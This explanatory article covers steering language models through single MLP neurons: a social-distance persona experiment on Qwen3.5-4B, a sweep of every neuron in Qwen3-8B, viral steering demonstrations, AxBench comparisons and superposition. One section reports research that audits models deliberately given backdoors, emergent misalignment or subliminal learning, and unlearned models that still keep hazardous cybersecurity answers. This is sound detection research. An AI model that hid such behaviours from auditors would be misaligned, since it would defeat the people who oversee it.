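Chawla and Dhiman did include random neurons, in a smaller study from November 2026. They wanted Qwen3.5-4B to play a "distant crush", someone who texts back sometimes warmly and sometimes guardedly. The model has 32 layers with 9,216 MLP neurons each, or 294,912 in total.

To choose among the neurons, they wrote two replies to each of eight messages, one guarded and one eager. For "Can we meet again soon?", the guarded reply says maybe next week and the eager one suggests tomorrow. They ran the model on all 16 replies, averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each reply, and took the mean difference between guarded and eager replies. They multiplied this difference by $\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert / m$ to express it as a dose, then ranked the neurons by the size of the dose.

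Sixteen replies are very few for choosing among 294,912 neurons. Even with no real difference between the two kinds of reply, each neuron would have a one in 128 chance of differing in the same direction in all eight pairs, so about 2,300 neurons would do so. The replies also differ in more than distance, since all the eager replies and none of the guarded ones contain an exclamation mark. Chawla and Dhiman say that the ranking only yields candidates. They settled on neuron 7515 in layer 9 after some exploratory trials, and the evidence for it has to come from pushing it on new messages.

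In the final test, the model played Sam, a 27-year-old texting a friend, and answered eight social messages and one arithmetic question. With three random seeds, this gave 27 replies per condition. Three language models rated how distant each reply was on a scale from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), without being told its condition.

| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
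| No push | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons in layer 9, dose 0.3 | 1.50 to 1.83 | 1.29 to 2.00 | 1.17 to 1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

Every rater's scores showed that neuron 7515 made Sam clearly more distant than any of the three random neurons did. But the random neurons also made Sam more distant, and the strongest had 38% to 48% of neuron 7515's effect at the same dose, depending on the rater. This was probably a side effect of disturbing the model, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random write vector should be nearly at right angles to any particular direction for social distance. Without the control, readers would have attributed the whole increase in distance to neuron 7515.

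Distance generally increased as the dose rose from 0 to 0.4. At 0.5 it stopped increasing and coherence dropped, so the replies became vaguer instead of colder. This fits Liu's account of a limited window for control. With negative doses, replies stayed coherent down to −0.5 when neuron 7515 was steered, but broke down at −0.5 with the random neuron used for comparison. The same dose can evidently damage coherence more with one neuron than with another, so matching doses does not guarantee a fair control.

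Even within the window, the push lowered coherence ratings from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6. When asked for 9 times 6, Sam answered correctly in all three trials without a push, but in only one of three with neuron 7515 at a dose of 0.3. In the other two it avoided the question, for example by saying "Who cares about math". When random neurons were pushed instead, eight of nine answers were correct. The arithmetic question also counts towards the distance ratings above, so part of the measured distance may come from Sam avoiding arithmetic.

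The researchers also reversed the push between messages to make Sam alternate between warm and cold. Across 24 planned switches in the final conversations, the raters judged that replies moved in the planned direction 18 to 21 times with neuron 7515, and 7 to 9 times with a random neuron on the same schedule. Cold turns had average distance ratings between 3.05 and 3.43. Warm turns averaged between 1.39 and 1.55, about the same as conversations without a push (1.52 to 1.65). Sam was already nearly as warm as the scale allows without a push, so the experiment shows that the push can switch distance on and off, but not that the opposite push adds warmth.

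There is little human confirmation of the effect, and only one reviewer's answers were recorded. When that reviewer noticed a difference between a pair of replies, the more distant one came from neuron 7515, but in many pairs the reviewer noticed none. The paper mentions two colleagues who agreed, but there are no records of their answers. Chawla and Dhiman describe the search as exploratory and their averages as descriptive. The effect is unlikely to be entirely absent, given the gap between neuron 7515 and the random neurons, but its size could easily differ on other messages.

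### Pushing all 442,368 neurons

Anyone with enough computing power can skip selecting neurons and push each one in turn. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* tests every MLP neuron in the model, 12,288 in each of 36 layers, by pushing it up, then down, and asking the model "Who are you?" The model normally answers that it is Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." It claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%.

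The pushes follow the same formula as Chawla and Dhiman's but are much stronger. The first attempt used a dose of 1.25, which adds a vector longer than the stream itself. If the reply was incoherent, the creators tried again at 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. The sweep took 1,891,603 replies. Each pairing of neuron and direction had at most three retries, so at least 38% of the pairings must have failed at the first dose. In Qwen3.5-4B, replies began to lose coherence when neuron 7515 was pushed at 0.5, the lowest of these doses. The library therefore shows the most extreme readable reply for each neuron, which may be far from what the neuron does at its normal activations.

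The question also makes personas easy to produce. A reply that starts with "I am" needs a noun, and a neuron that promotes words about disease may simply supply one. Such a reply doesn't show whether the model would keep playing a virus in a longer conversation, and the paper lists its use of a single prompt as a limitation.

The replies also aren't entirely reproducible. Graphics processors handle prompts in batches, and a batch's make-up slightly changes how numbers are rounded. Under strong pushes, this alone changed about a third of the replies. In a rerun of 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, 536 (92%) reproduced. The rate may be lower for less clear personas. A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, assigned all the labels, and no human has checked them.

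In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen applied the idea to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, and collected replies in which it spoke as an Egyptian sin-cleanser and as Rebellion personified. Breen points out that the collection can't be used to estimate how common such replies are, because it concentrates on the more promising layers. A later search covered 5,984 more pushes and 813 pairs of neurons, and an AI system picked out 42 discoveries for being surprising, specific and readable.

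### How many flukes to expect

A collection of striking replies raises a selection problem. A push could be a fluke, giving a striking answer to "Who are you?" for reasons peculiar to that prompt, in which case the answer is not evidence of what the neuron does elsewhere. If each push had a one in 10,000 chance of being a fluke, we would expect about 88 flukes among 884,736 pushes, and each would look like a discovery to someone who saw it alone. Even if the chance were one in a million, there would be a 59% chance of at least one fluke.

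Testing on new prompts can filter out flukes. If a fluke has a one in ten chance of giving a similar answer to a new prompt, about nine of the 88 would pass one further test and about one would pass two. Rerunning the original prompt in a different batch doesn't filter out flukes this way, because it tests only whether the answer depends on rounding.

The 34,220 personas are far too many to be one-in-10,000 flukes, so strong pushes on single neurons often change how Qwen3-8B describes itself. But because personas are this common, any single example is less impressive. At the library's rate of about one persona in 26 pushes, someone who pushed 100 randomly chosen neurons would have a 98% chance of finding at least one.

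### Viral demonstrations and their replications

In autumn 2026, an X account called @chiefofautism increased the activation of neuron 3838 in layer 34 of Qwen3.8 27B and posted the resulting text, which described people being tortured and burned. A smaller increase also produced violent text. VTC News, a Vietnamese outlet, reported that nobody had independently confirmed the result, and that such text isn't evidence that the model wants to harm anyone. Some readers had suspected that it was, and one asked whether the neuron might have revealed the model's honest intentions.

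The post is hard to evaluate without knowing how many neurons the poster tried and what other neurons do at the same steering strength. The result would be quite surprising if this was the first neuron tried, but not if it was the best of several hundred thousand.

Another demonstration, "ai-torture-chamber", steered small models towards pain using a direction instead of a single neuron, and they wrote vivid accounts of distress. Tom's Guide's *An AI ‘torture chamber’ went viral* says the developer Lynn Cole reported reproducing this in Qwen3-4B, then replacing the texts about pain with texts about constipation and flatulence. The model then wrote complaints about being unable to pass stool, though the prompts never mentioned it. Cole's report needs checking too, but swapping the concept is an excellent control. If the same procedure produces equally convincing first-person complaints about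 bowels the model doesn't have, the complaints about pain can't count as evidence of pain on their own.

Hobbyists also publish steering settings, each with a neuron, a strength and a name for the effect. Chawla and Dhiman tried four from an online catalogue called Neuronary before they searched for a neuron of their own, and none made Sam guarded but warm. "Partner" inserted the word "partner" into Sam's replies, and "Sleepy" made Sam bring up sleep. "Second Guesser" made the model repeat the prompt or drop the character, and "Secret obsession" produced repetitive nonsense.

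Calling all four failed replications would be unfair. Sleepy did make the model write about sleep, and there is no obvious reason why a sleepy neuron would make anyone play hard to get. Chawla and Dhiman also tested the recipes at only one dose, with their own prompts and reference passage. The results are more damaging for Secret obsession, where the text broke down, and for Partner, where a keyword appeared without the attitude its name suggests. Adding an affection neuron from the catalogue to neuron 7515 didn't help, because Sam became cute instead of guarded at every dose they tried.

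Others had audited the viral neurons a few weeks earlier. Chawla and Dhiman cite two reports by N. Watson and one by M. Bowling, all dated 25 or 26 October 2026, as finding that effects vary with the dose, the test and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. They conclude that many published recipes are fragile or nonspecific.

### Controls for a convincing claim

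| Check | Investment advice | Social distance | Sweep of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other neurons | Only candidates that passed the screen | Three random neurons in the final test | All neurons |
| New inputs | Firms held out during selection | New messages | None, one prompt |
| Opposite push | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Side effects | Seven benchmarks | Coherence, arithmetic, six assistant tasks | Coherence of the same reply |
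| Who judged | Automatic count of buys and sells | Three language models, one recorded human | One language model |

Random neurons are the most important control, and three are too few. If neuron 7515 were no different from the others in its layer, it would still have a one in four chance of ranking first among four. With nineteen random neurons, that chance would fall to one in 20. The size of the gap between neuron 7515 and the random neurons is also evidence, and here it is more persuasive than the ranking. A full sweep provides its own comparison, since it shows how often other neurons also give Qwen3-8B a new identity.

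The search favours neurons whose activations vary a lot, which gives the neuron it picks an advantage over random neurons. A stricter control would therefore use the same search to pick the comparison neurons. Chawla and Dhiman could swap the labels "guarded" and "eager" in half of their eight pairs, so that the two groups no longer differ consistently in distance, and push whichever neuron then ranks first. They could do this for all 35 ways of splitting the pairs into two groups of four. If those neurons made Sam as distant as neuron 7515 does, the original labels would not have mattered.

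The comparison should also account for how much each neuron damages the text. If a control neuron leaves the text intact at a dose of 0.3, or has already made it incoherent, comparing the two neurons at that dose gives little evidence of whether the chosen neuron has a specific effect. Experimenters could instead raise each control neuron's dose until coherence has fallen as much as it did with the chosen neuron, and then compare distance.

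Other checks test whether the effect changes as the claim predicts. A sign control pushes the neurons in the opposite direction, which should reverse or at least remove the effect. A position control applies the push at a different token, where a specific effect should usually be weaker. An exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, *do we need sparsity afterall*, reports that the effects of small sets of neurons in Gemma 2 2B passed both controls, as well as a control using random neurons.

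Controls help little if the experimenter keeps adjusting the neuron, the dose and the prompts until the result looks good. The final test needs a neuron and dose fixed in advance, prompts that played no part in choosing them, and raters who don't know which condition produced each reply. The report should also give the number of neurons and doses tried.

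## Neurons compared with dense directions, learned features and prompts

A neuron can steer a model better than random neurons at the same dose and still be a poor way to control it. Someone who wants text about birds could instead shift the whole residual stream in a "bird" direction, activate a feature learned by a second network, or ask for birds in the prompt.

### Steering vectors and SAE features

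To make a steering vector, one runs the model on texts that contain a concept and on texts that don't, and subtracts the average stream vector of the second group from that of the first:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ hold the stream vectors at one layer for the two groups of texts. If their averages are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1), the difference is (2, 0, 1). Dividing the difference by its length gives (0.89, 0, 0.45), so a push of strength 4 adds (3.6, 0, 1.8) to the stream at every token.

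A steering vector made from the output of an MLP block turns out to be a push on all the block's neurons. The output is a sum of write vectors times activations, so the difference between the two averages is

$$v_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i (\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-})\, w_{\text{out},i}$$

Adding this vector has the same effect as pushing each neuron by its own average difference. Steering with a few neurons pushes only those neurons, usually by more than their average differences.

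A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$z_f = \sigma(w_{\text{enc},f} \cdot x + b_f), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Each entry $f$ of the dictionary is a feature, with activation $z_f$ and vector $d_f$. In the SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models, $\sigma$ sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalises both the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the number of active features. Because training uses no labels, a language model usually works out afterwards what each feature represents, using the texts that activate the feature most.

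A feature has the same form as a GPT-2 neuron, with $w_{\text{enc}}$ in place of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $d_f$ in place of the write vector. But a neuron's weights are trained to predict text, while a feature's are trained to reconstruct activations from few parts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steer by clamping a feature. They compute all the features, set $z_f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add back the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

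$$x \leftarrow x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

Clamping an SAE feature also adds a fixed vector, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was.

### "Sparse" depends on what one counts

Suppose an SAE describes four neurons with four features, whose vectors over the neurons are (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). (A real SAE has many more features than the vector it describes has coordinates.)

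| Intervention | Change in the four neurons | Neurons changed | Change in the four features | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise feature 1 by 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Raise neuron 1 by 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| Raise neurons 1 and 2 by 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |

Raising one feature changes every neuron, and raising one neuron changes every feature. These two pushes have the same length, so neither is smaller in absolute terms. Ernst and colleagues write that features that are sparse in a learned dictionary are dense in the neuron basis.

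Steering with one neuron or one feature, like DSI's pushes, makes a dense change to the residual stream, and every neuron in the next MLP block takes the altered stream as input. Both interventions push the stream along a fixed direction, so "one neuron steers the model" and "one feature steers the model" are equally sparse descriptions. The interventions differ in how many directions the experimenter can choose from and how those directions came about.

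### Prompts and directions on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which DSI needed more than 64 units, compares dense directions, learned features and prompts, but none of the twelve steering methods it tested acted on individual neurons. It tested them at two layers each in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using sets of 500 concepts taken from the labels of published SAE features.

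These tests used the same number of training texts, the same unrelated instructions and the same scoring from 0 to 2 as the DSI tests, so an answer that ignored the instruction scored 0 however often it mentioned the concept. Each concept was tested at 14 steering strengths.

The prompting method put a request to include the concept, written by a language model, before the instruction. The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the AUROC for distinguishing texts with the concept from texts without it.

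| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to the stream) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
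| SAE feature, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting scored highest, even though it had no strength to tune and so was tried only once. The difference-in-means steering vector averaged 0.239, the same as if about one answer in six had scored 1.5 and the rest zero. Prompting's average was the same as if six in ten had scored 1.5 and the rest zero.

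Prompting's lead also grew with model size. From the 2B to the 9B version of Gemma, prompting's score rose from about 0.7 to 1.07, while ReFT-r1, the best of the methods that add a direction, scored no higher than 0.63 on either. Larger models follow instructions better, which helps prompting but does little for steering with a vector. Both Gemma models are small and date from 2024, so the gap may well be wider in current models.

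Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is fair if the aim is to find out which method best captures how a model represents a concept, but it hardly matters to someone who just wants the concept to appear in the answer.

Methods that detected concepts well did not always steer well, which matters for every method of choosing neurons. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer. Choosing SAE features using labelled texts instead of the features' own labels raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

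A direction that detects a concept well can be a bad direction to push in. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first coordinate, and an unrelated disturbance adds the same random amount to both coordinates. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the disturbance, so the direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly. But the concept only moves the stream along (1, 0), which is the direction a difference in means would find. Pushing along (1, −1) would also lower the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept.

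A neuron, like an SAE feature, has one vector for detecting a concept and another for steering the output. Ranking neurons by average precision tests only the first, the input vector. This is consistent with Suau and colleagues' finding that some groups further down the list steered better than the groups ranked near them.

The detection scores warrant some caution. Counting words alone scored 0.914, because texts that a language model writes about a concept tend to use the same words. The training texts with and without the concept also come from different writers, GPT-4o-mini and the Gemma model being steered, which supports the earlier suspicion about the 81 units shared by most of DSI's sets.

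### Better labels for SAE features

Wu and colleagues suspected that SAEs did badly partly because of their automated labels. These labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, so a feature chosen for steering by its label may represent something else.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this with human labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which an SAE feature was active. They counted the feature as predicting a tag when this share passed a threshold, and scored the match with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with little estimated effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

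With features chosen this way, SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B came close to LoRA but stayed below prompting. This is a large improvement, since SAE features had scored less than 0.2 on this model in AxBench, compared with about 0.6 for LoRA.

However, the comparison is biased in favour of the SAEs. Keeping only the 50 best pairs limits the test to concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, whereas the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested their methods on every concept on the list. A tag like "baseball" is also an easier target than many of the concepts in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen present tuning the strength separately for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report doing that too. The gain more likely comes from the better labels and the easier selection of concepts.

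The result shows that SAE features can steer a model after all. It also suggests that a method's score on AxBench depends as much on how one finds the right direction as on the kind of direction, and this should also be true of neurons.

Steering vectors have improved since AxBench too. Ernst and colleagues mention RePS, which trains them on preferences between answers, and HyperSteer, which uses another network to compute a vector suited to the model's current state. They also cite 2026 work by Feng and colleagues, who improved steering by restricting an intervention to a subset of neurons.

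### Neurons chosen from descriptions

Probes and steering vectors need labelled examples, and SAEs need a trained dictionary. In the second part of their work on the neuron basis, from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own MLP neurons can do the same jobs without either. They used models with public weights.

They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons that fit the concept, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description of the neuron, and the output of the J-lens, a tool they use to interpret write vectors. This method takes into account both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds. AxBench shows why choosing by activation alone can go wrong.

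"Without training" means without training for each concept. Someone still has to collect passages and write descriptions for hundreds of thousands of neurons in each new model. After that, a new concept needs only a search, whereas a new probe needs a new set of labelled texts.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is roughly what one would expect from the SAE results. In AxBench, using labelled texts to choose a feature raised AUROC by more than 0.2, and a trained classifier can also combine many units. Neurons are therefore most useful as detectors when nobody has labelled examples yet, and a classifier is probably better once there are a few hundred.

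Shone and Dunlap used the neurons' write vectors as steering vectors and found that these worked about as well as trained methods. They describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. Adding the vector at every token bypasses this switch.

The significance of neurons matching a trained vector depends on which vector they match, since the trained directions in AxBench scored from 0.026 to 0.543, with ReFT-r1 the highest. Even ReFT-r1 scored well below prompting, so neurons that only match these directions would presumably score below prompting too.

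Still, one would expect neurons to do worse than tie if their write vectors had nothing to do with concepts. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates. If the write vectors pointed in random directions, the best match for a given steering vector, counting both signs of every neuron, would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with it, and nearly all of the push would go in unrelated directions. So either training has lined up many write vectors with concepts people care about, or quite different directions can produce the same behaviour, or both. The four neurons in Qwen3-8B that could each switch the model from selling shares to buying them are an example of the second possibility.

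### Looking for hidden behaviours

Neurons have a clearer advantage for finding out what fine-tuning has done to a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the architecture, so neuron 500 in layer 10 of the old model corresponds to the neuron in the same position in the new one, and an auditor can compare the two directly. With SAEs, the auditor would have to trust that one trained on the old model still fits the new model, or train a second SAE and match its features to those of the first.

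Shone and Dunlap made this comparison on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours, and the methods could work from the weights. This is especially useful for backdoors, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could question the model for a long time and see nothing. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. The comparison requires the original model, which an outside auditor won't always have.

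Their study of "unlearning", the attempt to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, shows what such a comparison can uncover. It covered 23 public models, as Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports. On a multiple-choice test with 1,987 questions about cybersecurity, accuracy had dropped towards chance. But when Shone and Dunlap compared how probable each model found the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still put the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. (That doesn't show that these models could help with an actual attack, which the study did not test.)

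In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but remained weak on other text. They added noise that spoiled the answer, much as strong steering makes text incoherent, but here the effect is built into the weights and the topic triggers it. A neuron that normally contributes 1% of the stream's length would contribute half of it at 50 times the activation, and Sam's replies were already losing coherence at that dose.

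Because a few neurons caused the damage, undoing it took only a few. In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring random ones had almost no effect. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, puts the number at a few dozen out of about 460,000 and describes the recovery as partial. This is better evidence than most of the steering results that a small set of neurons can be enough, because training was known to have altered these neurons and random ones served as a control. But the result concerns a change that training had recently made. It doesn't show that the facts themselves are stored in a few dozen neurons, and Shone and Dunlap's own work on facts suggests that they aren't.

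Other unlearning methods left no such compact target. Gradient ascent, for example, trains a model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. A model trained this way seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it at the end, and it also got worse on text about other subjects.

### From a set of neurons to a subspace

Researchers can combine neurons and directions by first selecting neurons and then looking for directions among them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, did this for two faults, repeating the same text and agreeing with whatever the user believes (sycophancy). They studied 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families.

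They selected MLP neurons with an L1-penalised classifier, the kind used earlier to find the sentiment neuron. Then they looked for the few directions along which the selected neurons varied most when the behaviour was present. These directions span what they call a chart of the behaviour.

The chart makes it possible to move neurons along a shared direction instead of scaling each one. Suppose two selected neurons have activations 0 and 3, and the behaviour normally moves them together along the direction (0.8, 0.6). Doubling both activations gives (0, 6), since scaling leaves a zero activation at zero. Moving 5 steps along the shared direction gives (4, 6), which changes the two neurons in their normal proportion.

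Wang and colleagues built each chart twice, once from activations and once from what each neuron contributes to its layer's output $m$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the contribution is

$$\nu_i = \frac{(a_i\, w_{\text{out},i}) \cdot m}{\lVert m \rVert^2}$$

If three neurons add (4, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the layer's output is (3, 1), and their contributions are 1.2, −0.3 and 0.1. The contributions always add up to 1, and a negative one means the neuron partly cancels the output of the rest of the layer. A neuron can be active whenever a behaviour occurs and still contribute very little.

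In all the model families, a sparse set of neurons supported each of the two faults, and a few directions captured most of the variation in those neurons. Charts made from the neurons' contributions matched better across families than charts made from their activations, so different models apparently have more in common in what their neurons add than in when those neurons are active.

Further training by supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, substantially changed the charts' directions. Further training on rewards mostly kept the directions but changed how often or how strongly the model used them. A steering vector made before supervised fine-tuning may therefore point the wrong way afterwards.

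This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's conclusion that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already do, because each neuron can keep its write vector while fine-tuning changes which neurons are active together. That change alone would turn the directions of the chart. Nearly all the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B stayed the same after instruction tuning, which fits this explanation. If that stability holds more widely, single neurons could outlast the directions built from them. That would be a reason to prefer neurons for monitoring a model through many rounds of training, even where a trained vector steers just as well.

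## Do neurons hold one concept each? Superposition and the audits of 2026

A neuron that keeps its role through further training is useful for monitoring a model only if someone can tell what that role is. Until recently, most interpretability researchers doubted that anyone could do this for a typical neuron, mainly because of superposition. In October and November 2026, researchers at the startup Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows Program argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had believed.

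### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in 2022 with a toy network that squeezes many features through a few hidden coordinates and then tries to recover them. In its basic version, it computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $x$ lists how strongly each feature is present, $h$ holds the hidden coordinates, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W$ is the direction representing one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $b$ is a learned constant. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

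*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. The five directions can be placed 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. If every direction has length 1, a feature present at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along its two neighbours and −0.81 (the cosine of 144 degrees) along the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a constant removes the 0.31. That leaves 0.69 for the right feature, so the network lengthens every direction to 1.20 and sets $b$ to −0.45, which brings the reading back to 1. With these values, the network perfectly recovers any feature that occurs alone.

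Errors appear when two features occur together. If they are neighbours, each reads 1.45 instead of 1. If they are not neighbours, both read 0, and the absent feature between them reads 0.45. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a network given a dog and a heart together may misclassify them as an apple.

The alternative is to give each neuron one feature and always guess the average for the other three features. The table compares the total squared error of the two schemes, assuming the features occur independently and always at strength 1.

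| Chance that each feature is present | Five features in a pentagon | Two features stored, three guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0013 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.51 | 0.75 |

For rare features, the pentagon's error is more than twenty times smaller than that of dedicated neurons. Dedicated neurons do better only when each feature is present about a quarter of the time or more. Most concepts in text are much rarer than that. Few sentences mention birds or nickel, for example, so a language model seems to have a lot to gain from superposition.

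The price is that the neurons become hard to read. These are their activations when a single feature is present:

| Feature present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.20 | 0.37 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.37 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.14 |

Larger spaces have room for more features because random directions in them overlap less. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, this is about 0.016, so one other active feature causes almost no interference, while a hundred together typically cause about 0.16.

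The toy model shows that superposition can be useful, but not that language models use it. Its features are independent by design, whereas concepts such as dogs and leashes tend to appear together. It also applies no nonlinear function to its hidden coordinates, so they resemble coordinates of the residual stream more than MLP neurons.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts doesn't prove superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible causes. One is that the features lie at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, as when two neurons store one concept along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). A network can also represent features nonlinearly, in which case looking for directions is a mistake.

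### Why researchers turned to learned features

In 2023, a team at OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL automatically. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text, and the team scored how well the predictions followed the real activations. Cammarata, who started the project, says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That is roughly 5,200 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons.

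A low score could mean that a neuron had no simple meaning, that GPT-4 missed it, or that GPT-4 found it but predicted the activations badly. The result was still discouraging, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* gave similar evidence that year. A human rater scored neurons and SAE features from a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

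Image models provided similar evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared explanations of single neurons in AlexNet with explanations of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neuron explanations were less complete and harder to understand.

These results were a good reason to train a second network and study its features instead. But the comparisons used small or old models, and Cammarata now argues that both the models and the tools explain the results.

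### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested the case for SAEs by asking how many units a circuit needs to carry out a task, and whether it needs fewer when the units are SAE features. This test did not require interpreting any neuron.

The task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts follow four templates. An example of the easiest is "The parents", which should be followed by "are". A harder example is "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" whether the second noun is "car" or "cars". Each prompt has a counterpart with the subject switched from singular to plural, or the reverse.

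Arora and colleagues scored every unit on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the $k$ units with the highest scores and set each of the others to its average. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs and repeated this for different values of $k$. They call one kind of unit sparser than another if it gets close to the ideal scores (1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness) with a smaller $k$. For comparison they used published SAEs with eight times as many features as there are coordinates in the vectors they describe.

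The result depended on how they scored the units. With integrated gradients, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the twins by a simplified gradient. To simplify the gradient, RelP holds parts of the calculation constant, such as attention weights and the divisor in normalisation. It also treats Swish, which is $z\,\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, as $z$ times a fixed number.

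At $z = 2$, for example, Swish returns 1.76. Its ordinary slope there is 1.09, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.18, which is too much. With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.88, slope times input gives exactly 1.76. This way the credit that RelP hands out adds up to what the model computed. (Ernst and colleagues' modified gradient works on the same principle.)

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues always measured both on the unmodified model, so the simplified gradient affects only which neurons they pick. They report supporting results for two Gemma 2 models, and the main findings also held without paired prompts.

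This removes one argument for SAEs, that neuron circuits are hopelessly large. It is weaker evidence about what individual neurons mean, because a neuron in the agreement circuit could also respond to Bengali and this test would not detect it. Agreement is also a narrow skill, and the count excludes attention, which runs normally while the researchers ablate MLP neurons.

Arora and colleagues' second task involves meaning more than the first. To name the capital of the state a city is in, the model first has to work out the state. They found small sets of neurons that carry out such steps, including the one from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

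### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper that Cammarata helped write, presented it as responding to a mixture of unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that it detects a V shape.

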